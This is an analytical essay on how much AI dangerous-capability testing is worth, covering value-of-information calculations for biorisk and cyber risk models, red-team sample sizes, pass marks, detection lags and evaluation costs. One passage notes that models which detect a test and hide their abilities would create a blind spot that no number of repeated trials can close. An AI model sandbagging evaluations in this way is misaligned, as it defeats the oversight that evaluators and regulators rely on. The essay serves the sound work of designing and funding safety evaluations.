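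Models had quickly reached the top of the scale on most of the public benchmarks. Of the three most commonly used, only the Virology Capabilities Test still left room for higher scores, and models had already passed the 22.1% that expert virologists scored on questions in their own specialities. Ho and Berg consider a low score good evidence that a model adds little risk, but find a high score ambiguous because the benchmarks leave out so much of what an attacker would have to do. The companies' tests barely covered physical skill or access to a laboratory. The review dates from June 2025, before Hong and colleagues had reported the results of their laboratory trial.

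In the illustration, a knowledge test has value only when a model fails it, because a pass leaves the safeguards in place. A benchmark that every current model passes is therefore worth nothing for this decision. A harder benchmark would need a sensitivity above 92% to be worth anything, even if it never flagged a model that lacked the knowledge. The threshold is this high because wrongly clearing a model costs an expected $7 billion, while rightly clearing one saves $5 billion, and models with the knowledge are nine times as common as models without it.

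A hands-on trial isn't necessarily better than a knowledge test, because its value depends on its sensitivity. The Hong trial had a sensitivity of 0.73 for a tripling of the odds of success. A hands-on trial with that sensitivity and a 5% false-flag rate would be worth about $1.2 billion here. With the Hong trial's sensitivity of 0.36 for a doubling, it would be worth nothing, even though certainty about the hands-on step is worth eight times as much as certainty about knowledge. EVPPI shows where a good test would be most useful, but not whether anyone can build one.

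The main argument for knowledge tests is that they are cheap. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio estimates in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for a laboratory trial large enough to be informative. Developers can also rerun a benchmark on every new model. A knowledge test with even a small chance of correctly clearing a model could therefore be worth buying, but a test that every model passes would not be, even at a low price.

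SecureBio also proposes using laboratory trials to find out which benchmark results correlate with actual success in the lab. I think this is the strongest argument for more computer-based tests, because a test checked this way would give evidence about the hands-on step. If it predicted hands-on uplift with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, it would be worth about $2.2 billion in the illustration, more than four times the value of knowing the truth about the knowledge step.

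### Two attempts at a larger scale

Real risk models have far more than two steps. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. Each covers one kind of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The team split the attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. They then estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage, first without AI and then with AI models that had different scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks.

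Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. That scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, so for the others the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and their estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases less than a tenth of the human experts'.

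Murray and colleagues ranked the four factors in two ways. They used Shapley values to divide the AI-driven change in risk among the factors, and found that no factor dominated across the nine scenarios. They also used Borgonovo indices, which measure how much the distribution of total risk shifts when one factor is fixed, and found that all four contributed similarly to the uncertainty. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

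Neither measure is an EVPPI, because neither includes a decision. The team's methodology paper recommends experiments that maximise the value of information, but describes these as the experiments that could most change the uncertainty about the risk. The two criteria can rank experiments differently. Suppose that, in the two-step illustration, safeguards would avert either $30 billion or $90 billion of harm if the model is dangerous, with equal probability. Learning which figure is true would move the safeguards' expected benefit up or down by $5.4 billion. Learning about the knowledge step would typically move it by less, with a standard deviation of $3.6 billion. A ranking by uncertainty therefore puts the size of the harm above the knowledge step. But safeguards are worth buying at either figure, so learning the size of the harm would not change the decision and its EVPPI is zero, while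 that of the knowledge step is $0.5 billion.

Marx (2026), in *Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling*, calculated EVPPI for a risk model built almost entirely by software. Marx, an independent researcher, did the work during a weekend hackathon in April 2026. One language model extracted causal chains from a US biodefence report, each leading from a source of risk through one to five intermediate steps to a harm. A second merged steps that meant the same thing, then gave low, middle and high estimates for the probability of each step and the size of each harm.

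Marx computed EVPPI by nested simulation. An outer loop draws a possible value for one step. For that value, an inner loop draws values for everything else many times, averages the harm under each action and picks the best action. The program averages the results of these choices over the outer draws and compares that average with the result of the best single action chosen without knowing the step's value. With 1,000 draws in each loop, a model of 200 steps needs 200 million runs for every action considered. Oakley and colleagues found this method infeasible in one complex case study because it needed too many samples. Too few inner draws also bias the answer upwards, because the program sometimes picks an action that looks best only by chance.

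The steps with the highest EVPPI were unmitigated transmission in the first wave of an epidemic, an uncontrolled first wave, and contradictory policies between government agencies. Of the 27 steps in the ranking, only the mass production of tailored anti-vaccine content describes something an AI model would do, and it came 25th. This is partly because the source document covers biodefence in general, but the ranking is still a poor guide to which AI evaluation to build, one of the uses Marx had in mind.

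The EVPPI ranking also differed from one by Birnbaum importance, which measures how much expected harm changes when a step is switched on or off. Contradictory agency policies ranked third by EVPPI but 42nd by Birnbaum importance, while a decline in vaccine effectiveness ranked 13th by EVPPI and first by Birnbaum importance. Some difference is expected because a step can matter greatly even when there is nothing useful left to learn about it. But nobody has checked these results against expert estimates, and Marx warns readers not to base decisions on them. He says that he is not a biorisk expert, that nobody had properly reviewed the code, and that safety filters repeatedly blocked prompts about biology, so the model may leave out some of the most dangerous risks.

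### How invented priors distort the ranking

EVPPI depends on the spread of the prior as well as its average. Suppose a study of the hands-on step would reveal a probability of danger instead of a yes or no. If that probability is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, learning it is worth $2.5 billion, because the decision maker drops the safeguards half the time. If it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the average is still 0.2, but safeguards are worth buying either way, so the study is worth nothing.

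An overconfident source of priors can make an important question look settled. Language models are a particular concern because the experts they simulated in the SaferAI study gave narrower ranges than the human experts did. Priors that are too wide lead to spending on questions that specialists could already answer.

The value of testing a step can also depend on how the steps are assumed to be related. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, notes that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent. This is rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Modelling the connections is laborious, since ten parameters have 45 pairs. In the main illustration the assumption makes little difference. But if both steps had a prior of 0.2 and were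 independent, the chance of danger would be 4%, the decision maker would not buy safeguards, and the EVPPI would be $1.4 billion for each step. If the two capabilities always came together, the chance would be 20%, the decision maker would buy safeguards, and the EVPPI would be $4.0 billion for either step.

### How a short list of actions distorts it

EVPPI counts only the value of switching between actions on the analyst's list. Suppose the decision maker could also withhold the model, which would avert all $120 billion of harm at a cost of $20 billion. Without a test, they would still choose safeguards. But if they learned that the model gives hands-on help, they would withhold it, and the EVPPI of that step would rise from $4.0 billion to $11.8 billion. The EVPPI of the knowledge step would stay at $0.5 billion, because learning that the model has the knowledge wouldn't justify withholding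 it.

Leaving an action out of the analysis can also make information look too valuable. If someone found a $1 billion safeguard that worked as well as the $5 billion one, testing the hands-on step would be worth only $0.8 billion, because unnecessary safeguards would cost less.

Marx's formula picks the best action from a set of interventions, but the paper never lists them, so readers cannot tell what decision testing a high-ranking step would change. The formula also minimises only harm. Unless the cost of each intervention is somehow counted as harm, the formula gives no value to learning that a safeguard is unnecessary, which is the source of all the value in the two-step illustration.

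*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (*Science*, February 2026) argues that the information an evaluation provides has several dimensions, so no single metric can compare evaluations. EVPPI produces a single number, but it applies only to one decision maker with one list of actions. A developer choosing safeguards and a regulator deciding whether to block a release could rank the same tests differently and both be correct.

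The ranking of the steps may still be more reliable than their estimated values. The hands-on step ranks first under all three lists of actions tried here, although its value ranges from $0.8 billion to $11.8 billion. Jackson, Raman and colleagues make a similar point about risk models that give different estimates of expected damage but identify the same best intervention. A funder choosing between two tests could repeat the calculation with several experts' priors and every action the developer would seriously consider, and rely on the ranking only if it stays the same.

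## How strong a clean result must be to change a release decision

Once a funder has chosen which capability to test, they can pay for more trials or better ones. Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research arm, compares the two in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July 2026 preprint. Red teams try to draw harmful answers out of a model. Kaur calculates how far a clean result, meaning no harmful answers, should move a decision maker towards release.

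### The release threshold

Kaur puts the release rule from the running example in general form. A clean result justifies free release only if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (loss ratio × prior odds)

In the running example the limit is 0.467, which both tests meet. Kaur's own example is a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay and starts from even odds. The limit is then 0.01, and test B misses it because its ratio, 0.11, is eleven times as high. If the loss ratio times the prior odds is less than 1, the limit is above 1 and the developer would release without any test.

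### How many clean trials a release needs

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts. Suppose that an unacceptable model gives harmful answers to a share p of them and an acceptable model to half that share. Kaur uses a halving because it is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. If the trials are independent, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ for the unacceptable model and (1 − p/2)ⁿ for the acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is therefore

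[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Setting this equal to the limit and solving for n gives

n = ln(limit) / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)] ≈ −2 ln(limit) / p

The last column of the table gives Kaur's figures. The middle column applies the same formula to the running example.

| Harm rate p | Clean trials needed in the running example (limit 0.467) | Clean trials needed by Kaur's regulator (limit 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
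| 1 in 100 | 152 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,524 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15,242 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 152,427 | 921,028 |

The number of trials needed to change a release decision rises in proportion to the rarity of the harm, so a much larger benchmark can be worth no more than a small one. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.97 on 520 prompts and 0.77 on 5,200. The developer in the running example would restrict release after either result, so the extra 4,680 prompts add no value.

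Radner and Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that the first small amount of information can have a marginal value of zero. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) argues that this depends on how the amount is measured, and that under a natural measure even the first bit of information has some value. But a funder pays by the prompt, and when information is measured in prompts, its value does stay flat at first.

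Kaur assumes no evaluation can run more than 100,000 independent trials. Even with that many trials, a clean result cannot halve the odds of danger if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging benchmarks and rely on other evidence. Nobody has measured whether the rates for biological, chemical or nuclear misuse are that low, and Kaur doesn't claim they are.

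Engineers of safety-critical software met this problem much earlier. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that standard statistical methods would require impractical amounts of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that some systems had to fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years.

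### How eight existing suites compare

Kaur checked eight public test suites against these numbers. Seven have at least 299 prompts, which keeps the chance of a false clean result below 5% at a harm rate of 1 in 100. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a suite needs about 3,000 prompts to meet the same standard, but the largest has only 2,100. A model with that harm rate would give no harmful answers on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, 59% of the time.

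Comparing two models is harder. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The eight suites' chances of detecting it range from 15% to 59%.

The audit compares the suites only by their number of prompts, because Kaur assumed the harm rates and applied the same ones to every suite. It does not measure how well any suite separates dangerous models from safe ones. The suites include XSTest, which measures whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench, which is a multiple-choice exam.

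Kaur also compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Most real users aren't attackers, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks. Kaur thinks collecting real attack prompts should come before expanding the existing benchmarks.

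### Why a perfect score can be the wrong pass mark

The sample sizes give the number of clean trials that would justify release, but not how often an acceptable model would produce them. An acceptable model with a harm rate of 0.5% has only about a 1% chance of answering 915 prompts without a harmful answer. Kaur's regulator would therefore turn away about 99 of every 100 such models, and the test would be worth very little because it would almost never change the decision.

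A better rule allows a few harmful answers. If a dangerous model has a harm rate of 1% and a safe one has a rate of 0.5%, one harmful answer in 520 prompts is still evidence that the model is safe, because a dangerous model would give about five. The likelihood ratio of that result is 0.15, which would justify free release in the running example. The next table gives the value of both rules at these harm rates.

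| Prompts | Value if only a clean result leads to free release (units) | Most harmful answers that still justify free release | Value if the developer uses that pass mark (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 300 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 6 | 6.8 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 20 | 11.8 |

Under the first rule, a benchmark loses almost all its value as it grows, because even safe models stop passing. With the right pass mark, it keeps gaining value, and at 3,000 prompts it is worth more than test B (9.6 units). Before paying for more prompts, a funder should therefore ask what pass mark the developer will use.

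If a safe model never gives a harmful answer, for instance because it can't do the task at all, it always passes and the problem disappears. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, the regulator then needs 459 clean trials instead of 915.

### Better trials instead of more trials

Kaur extends the formula to any procedure for drawing out harmful answers. If one trial succeeds on a share q₁ of dangerous models and a share q₀ of safe ones, a clean trial has a likelihood ratio of (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀). Kaur measures how well the procedure discriminates between the two kinds of model in bits, where each bit of evidence halves the odds of danger:

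discrimination = |log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]|

A procedure that succeeds on 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones provides 3.17 bits of evidence per clean trial. A benchmark needs about 4,400 clean prompts to match that when the harm rate is 1 in 1,000. Three clean trials would satisfy the regulator, while the benchmark would need 9,204 clean prompts. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and Kaur doesn't attribute them to any published procedure.

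A trial here is a whole campaign, so an expert who sends a model a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and carrying nothing over. Kaur warns that counting the messages as separate trials is the most likely way to misuse the method in the evaluator's favour.

The comparison with 4,400 prompts understates the campaign's advantage because it covers only the strength of a clean result. A safe model would pass the campaign 90% of the time but would finish the benchmark without a harmful answer only 11% of the time. The campaign is as accurate as test B, so it is worth 9.6 units in the running example. The benchmark is worth 1.2 units if the developer requires a clean result and 3.2 with the best pass mark.

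A high success rate on dangerous models is not enough to make a clean result strong evidence of safety. If a procedure succeeds on 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones, five clean trials provide 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one clean trial of the better procedure. A safe model would also pass all five trials less than once in 10,000 attempts. The attack success rate that red teams usually report doesn't distinguish between these two procedures.

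To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a model they already know to have the capability. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them. q₀ is harder to estimate, but an upper bound may be enough. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is at most 0.3, the likelihood ratio of a clean trial is at most about 0.14, well below the limit in the running example.

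### What repetition can't fix

Running a cheap test several times can be a good substitute for running an expensive one once. In the running example, a single run of test B is worth 9.6 units, while two independent runs of test A are worth 8.6, three are worth 9.4 and four are worth 10.8. Many independent runs of one experiment can also be more informative than equally many runs of another, even if a single run is not. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) gives conditions under which this happens.

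But suppose that 15% of dangerous models are indistinguishable from safe ones on test A, because its tasks leave out what those models can do. Repeating the test won't catch them, so even unlimited runs would be worth at most 14 − 30 × 0.15 = 9.5 units, slightly less than one run of test B.

A blind spot of this kind also limits how strong a clean result can be. If a share b of dangerous models look safe in every trial, the likelihood ratio of a clean result cannot fall below b. The developer in the running example could tolerate a blind spot of almost 47%, but a blind spot of just 1% would prevent any clean result from convincing Kaur's regulator. Models that detect the test and hide their abilities in every trial would create such a blind spot, because further trials would add no evidence about what they can do.

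Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined a similar doubt. Their example was a safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station, with a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. If the tests are independent, 99% confidence in that target requires between 10,000 and 100,000 tests without a failure. They then imagined an assessor who allows a 5% chance that the results are positively correlated, and calculated the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs. This confidence rises over the first clean tests, peaks and then falls towards zero. An assessor would also see a very long clean run if the tests were too easy or the software that checks the answers were broken.

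This is deliberately a worst case, but the remedy applies more widely. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) recommends first using other evidence to rule out such explanations, including a flaw that stops the test generator from producing the inputs that cause failures. For an AI test, a positive control can provide some of that evidence.

Milder dependence reduces the effective number of trials. Benchmark writers often produce a large family of prompts from one template, and a model tends to respond to them similarly. The usual correction, which Kaur calls a rough approximation, divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent prompts. At the same correlation, a benchmark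 with 20 families could never count as more than 200 independent prompts, however many paraphrases its writers add.

Published results rarely include the data needed for this correction. Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, for example, gives four harmful cases among 328 prompts. But the company sampled five answers to each prompt, and it doesn't say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Kaur reviewed nine such documents from AI developers and found none that reported how strongly results within a family of prompts were correlated.

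### A harm rate is not a capability

The harm rate in these formulas depends on the test as well as the model. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) found that reported vulnerability scores can vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on which evaluator judges the answers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for comparing attack success rates and, by Kaur's account, concludes that studies rarely meet them.

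The rate also depends on how often the tester asks and how the question is worded. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per question, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Harmless rewording of one question about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's estimated chance of answering harmfully from about one in a million to 19%.

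Angell and colleagues drew more than three million answers from each model, so computing power alone does not limit a test to Kaur's ceiling of 100,000 trials. The limit comes from the supply of independent questions, and their test had only 313.

Angell and colleagues also found a way to measure how often a model gives rare answers using fewer samples. They adjust the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sample answers from that version, and weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe version. This matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Kaur concedes that the limit on rare harms would move if someone found a method that needs fewer trials than the formula implies. The activation method is a partial example, because it reduces the samples needed for each question but doesn't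 supply new questions. It also requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tried it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the results for untested questions. They estimated how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extended it to a larger number of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts assume that users' questions resemble the test questions. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) aims to make the existing test more efficient by choosing which prompts to sample repeatedly on a fixed budget.

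A dangerous-capability evaluation usually tests whether a model can do something at all, which Kaur treats as a separate question. A clean benchmark result is almost no evidence that a model lacks an ability if even a capable model would rarely show it in response to the prompts. A harmful output that testers can reproduce is much stronger evidence that the model has the ability. If the test procedure always succeeds on a capable model and wrongly reports success on an incapable one 5% of the time, a reported success multiplies the odds of danger by 1 / 0.05 = 20 under Kaur's formula. If the procedure succeeds on a capable model only half the time, the factor is 10.

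In the running example, such a finding changes the decision only if the prior is low enough that the developer would otherwise release freely. At a prior of 0.1, a factor of 10 raises the probability of danger to 53%, so the developer restricts release.

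## What a larger testing budget buys in earlier warning

The calculations so far concern a decision about one model. Developers and governments also test successive models to learn when AI crosses a danger threshold. A weak test may eventually show the crossing, but until then people use dangerous models without safeguards. A larger testing budget can shorten the detection lag, which is the time between a model crossing the threshold and the tests showing it.

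### How sensitivity turns into delay

In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han of Teesside University place all danger on one scale. A model's true level, y_t, rises as AI improves. The testers have tests along the whole scale, and a model always fails tests above its true level. Their estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which the model succeeds.

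The quality of the tests at level u is r(u), which the three researchers call test sensitivity. It is a rate of detection per unit of danger, so it can exceed 1, unlike the sensitivity in the running example. The probability that the tests show a model has crossed the threshold y* is

P(ŷ ≥ y*) = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y* to y_t

Only tests between the threshold and the model's true level count toward detection. If r is a constant k, the integral is k(y_t − y*). With k = 0.5 and a model 2 units past the threshold, the chance of detection is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. Doubling k raises that chance to 86%, and doubling k again raises it to 98%.

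These percentages are sensitivities, as in the running example. The model has no false flags, so specificity is 1. If every dangerous model were 2 units past the threshold, the test would be worth 3.0 units at k = 0.5, 9.9 at k = 1 and 13.5 at k = 2. Doubling k from 0.5 to 1 adds 7.0 units, and doubling it again adds 3.5.

The bias of the estimate is its average distance from the truth:

bias = E[ŷ] − y_t

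If k stays constant, the bias approaches −1/k as models improve, so the tests understate the danger by about 2 units at k = 0.5 and 1 unit at k = 1.

To illustrate the lag, the researchers use a danger scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5, and danger rises by one unit per time step. In two of their four scenarios, almost no tests cover danger levels more than one unit past the threshold. The last column below applies their formula to the five steps after the crossing and counts a missed crossing as five steps undetected.

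| Test sensitivity | Chance of missing the crossing | Average lag when the tests show it (steps) | Average time undetected (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | almost 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, falling to 0.1 at level 6 | 9% | just under 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 throughout | 8% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.5, falling to 0.1 at level 6 | 41% | 1.27 | 2.8 |

The tests in the last row are worse than those in the row above, but their average lag is shorter because many of the late detections have become misses, which the average leaves out. A funder who compared tests by average lag alone could pay for the worse one, so the time undetected is a better basis for deciding how much to pay.

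The level of danger the tests measure matters as much as their quality. When the researchers move the threshold above the highest level the tests can measure, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80% at either rate, because strong tests below a threshold can't show that a model has passed it. But if the whole budget goes to tests at the threshold, nobody sees models approaching it, so the researchers advise splitting a fixed budget between tests just ahead of current models and harder ones. They also warn against starting late, because the testers must then build the same tests in less time and with less idea of how fast the danger is rising.

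Nobody has fitted this model to a real evaluation. Published test results don't reveal r(u), real tests sometimes flag safe AI models, and a single scale can't represent an AI model that is strong in biology and weak in hacking.

### When the budget runs out at the hard end

Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, replaced the abstract scale with task length, the time a skilled person needs for a task. Using data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, he fitted a curve for how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Bova assumed that horizons double every seven months and simulated tests every three months from 2025 to 2030.

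In METR's data, doubling the length of a task roughly doubled the cost of having a model attempt it. Bova defined a full evaluation as one with tasks ranging from those the current model solves 90% of the time to those it solves 10%. When money is short, his simulated testers drop the hardest tasks first. Because cost grows with length, halving the budget roughly halves the length of the longest task they can afford.

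Other evidence broadly supports the cost assumption. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, finds that frontier models complete tasks at their time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have grown longer.

Bova set the danger threshold at a horizon of 2^20 seconds (about 291 hours, or 12 days, of work) and compared two ways of interpreting the results. The first is a weighted score that counts harder tasks for more. A model exactly at the threshold would score about 62.5 on the full evaluation. Without the hardest tasks, a model must do better on the others to reach that score, and may never reach it. In the simulations, this method detected the crossing of the threshold late or not at all unless the budget was close to full.

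The second method fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. It can extrapolate from shorter tasks, and it still detected the crossing on time after large budget cuts. A funder might therefore gain more warning by changing how testers analyze the results than by paying for more tests.

The simulation favours the logistic method, however, because Bova generated the results from a logistic curve with a fixed slope. The slopes in METR's data vary considerably from model to model, and METR did not think its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were robust. The method also requires someone to measure how long people take on each task.

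### What faster progress does to a lag

Seven months is now too long an estimate for the doubling time, which *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) puts at roughly four months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated the doubling time for cyber tasks at eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the revised trend predicted, though AISI could not tell whether they marked a lasting change.

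Some lags are fixed in calendar time, for instance because a government tests once a year or new tasks take months to build. Faster progress makes these lags more dangerous. During a 12-month lag, the length of task that models can complete grows 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months and eightfold if it doubles every four. On Bova's assumptions, the cost of a full evaluation would grow by the same factors.

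Other lags arise because the tests are too easy. If a model has to go one doubling past the threshold before the tests show it, the lag is seven months on the old trend and four on the new one. Removing this gap therefore gives fewer months of warning than it used to.

There is also less time to build harder tests. A model with a 16-hour horizon is 4.2 doublings short of Bova's threshold. Those doublings would take 29 months at the old rate and 17 months at the new one.

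### From months of warning to a price

A shorter lag is worth

chance that the model is dangerous × harm averted per month × months gained × chance that someone acts

Suppose the developer in the running example has released its model after a clean result on test A. The chance that the model is dangerous is then 0.09 / 0.72, or 12.5%. Suppose also that the 100 units of harm would build up at a steady 5 units a month for 20 months, and that restricting the release would prevent any further harm. If a larger budget for follow-up tests would bring the warning forward by four months, and the developer has an even chance of acting on it, the larger budget is worth 0.125 × 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 1.25 units.

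The months of lag are unlikely to be equally harmful. Suppose the harm per month doubles whenever the task length does, and that this happens every four months. A 12-month lag then does as much harm as 40 months at the initial rate. Cutting the lag from 12 months to 8 would prevent four times as much harm as cutting it from 4 months to zero, so the first months of extra warning are the most valuable.

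When a capability first appears, it may be too expensive for most attackers to use. Cottier (2025) reports in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. At those rates, a capability becomes a hundred times cheaper in about eight months to two years. A well-funded test can reveal the capability while it is still expensive, which gives defenders time to prepare. Cottier suggests that thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year.

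### The warning that token limits hide

A budget can also run out in the middle of a task. Testers usually limit the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that a model may use in one attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises with the time a person would take to do it, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated attack on a computer network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

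On AISI's narrower cyber tasks, the best models' time horizon at 80% reliability is about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. AISI estimated both figures by fitting logistic curves, so that method doesn't correct for a low token limit. With the lower limit, models fail tasks that are still in the test but that they would have completed with more tokens.

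These figures allow a rough estimate of the lag. If the danger threshold were a 14-hour task, the test with the larger limit would show the crossing now, and the one with the smaller limit would show it 2.8 doublings later, or about 13 months at AISI's February rate.

The longer attempts are cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 per attempt with the 50-million limit, and a maximum below $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks, the number in AISI's suite, would cost about $3,600 per model. If a unit in the running example is a million dollars, 13 months of warning are worth about $4 million. The spending would break even if the chance that someone acts on the warning were only about 1 in 2,300. The harm figure is invented, and the cost excludes staff time and task development, but these inputs would have to change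 enormously to make the smaller limit the better choice.

Raising the token limit further gives diminishing returns. AISI found that each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. Another 25 points would require a total of 1.25 billion tokens.

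AISI and the security company Irregular suggest looking for the limit at which the cost per success is lowest. That limit is a good estimate of what an economical attacker would spend, but it could be too low for a warning system because a state might pay far more for a single success.

Larger limits also help much more on some tests than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity and let the models submit many answers to each task.

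| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Larger limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
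| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On AISI's suite of 71 cyber tasks, the performance of all ten models tested was still improving as the token budget reached its limit of 50 million. A funder could first run a few tasks at several token limits, then pay for longer attempts only where success is still rising.

The scoring method can exaggerate these gains. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the model's submissions was correct, so a higher limit could never lower the score. In half of the runs, they told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. The feedback is realistic for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked. But someone following instructions for growing a virus may not know for weeks whether they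 worked, so a test with this feedback would flag some models that give such a person little help.

Extra computation doesn't always help. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks and found that setting a model to reason harder lowered its accuracy in most runs.

### What the tests cost to run

Most public prices are for ordinary tests of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, collects these prices.

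| Test | Cost of one full run for one agent |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (50 software problems) | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA (questions that need research and tools) | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench (75 machine-learning competitions) | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench (replicating 20 research papers) | about $9,500 |

The cost of running an evaluation varies widely because it depends on the model and on the software around it. On one test of web browsing, an agent that cost $1,577 to run scored 40%, while another scored 42% for $171. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), running one agent on eight benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running the most expensive model it lists once through a software benchmark with images costs more than $2,200.

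Repeating the tests multiplies these costs. Kapoor and Stroebl ran each combination of model and benchmark once, making 21,730 attempts for about $40,000. Hugging Face's article estimates that running each combination eight times, enough to measure how consistently the agents succeed, would cost about $320,000.

Longer tasks would cost much more. At a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, paying a person to do one task at Bova's threshold would cost $29,000. If models still cost 3% of that, one attempt would cost about $870, and five attempts at each of 50 such tasks would cost about $220,000. Paying a specialist to do each of the 50 tasks once, to measure how long it takes, would cost almost $1.5 million, but testers can reuse those measurements for every later model.

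### Saving money without losing the warning

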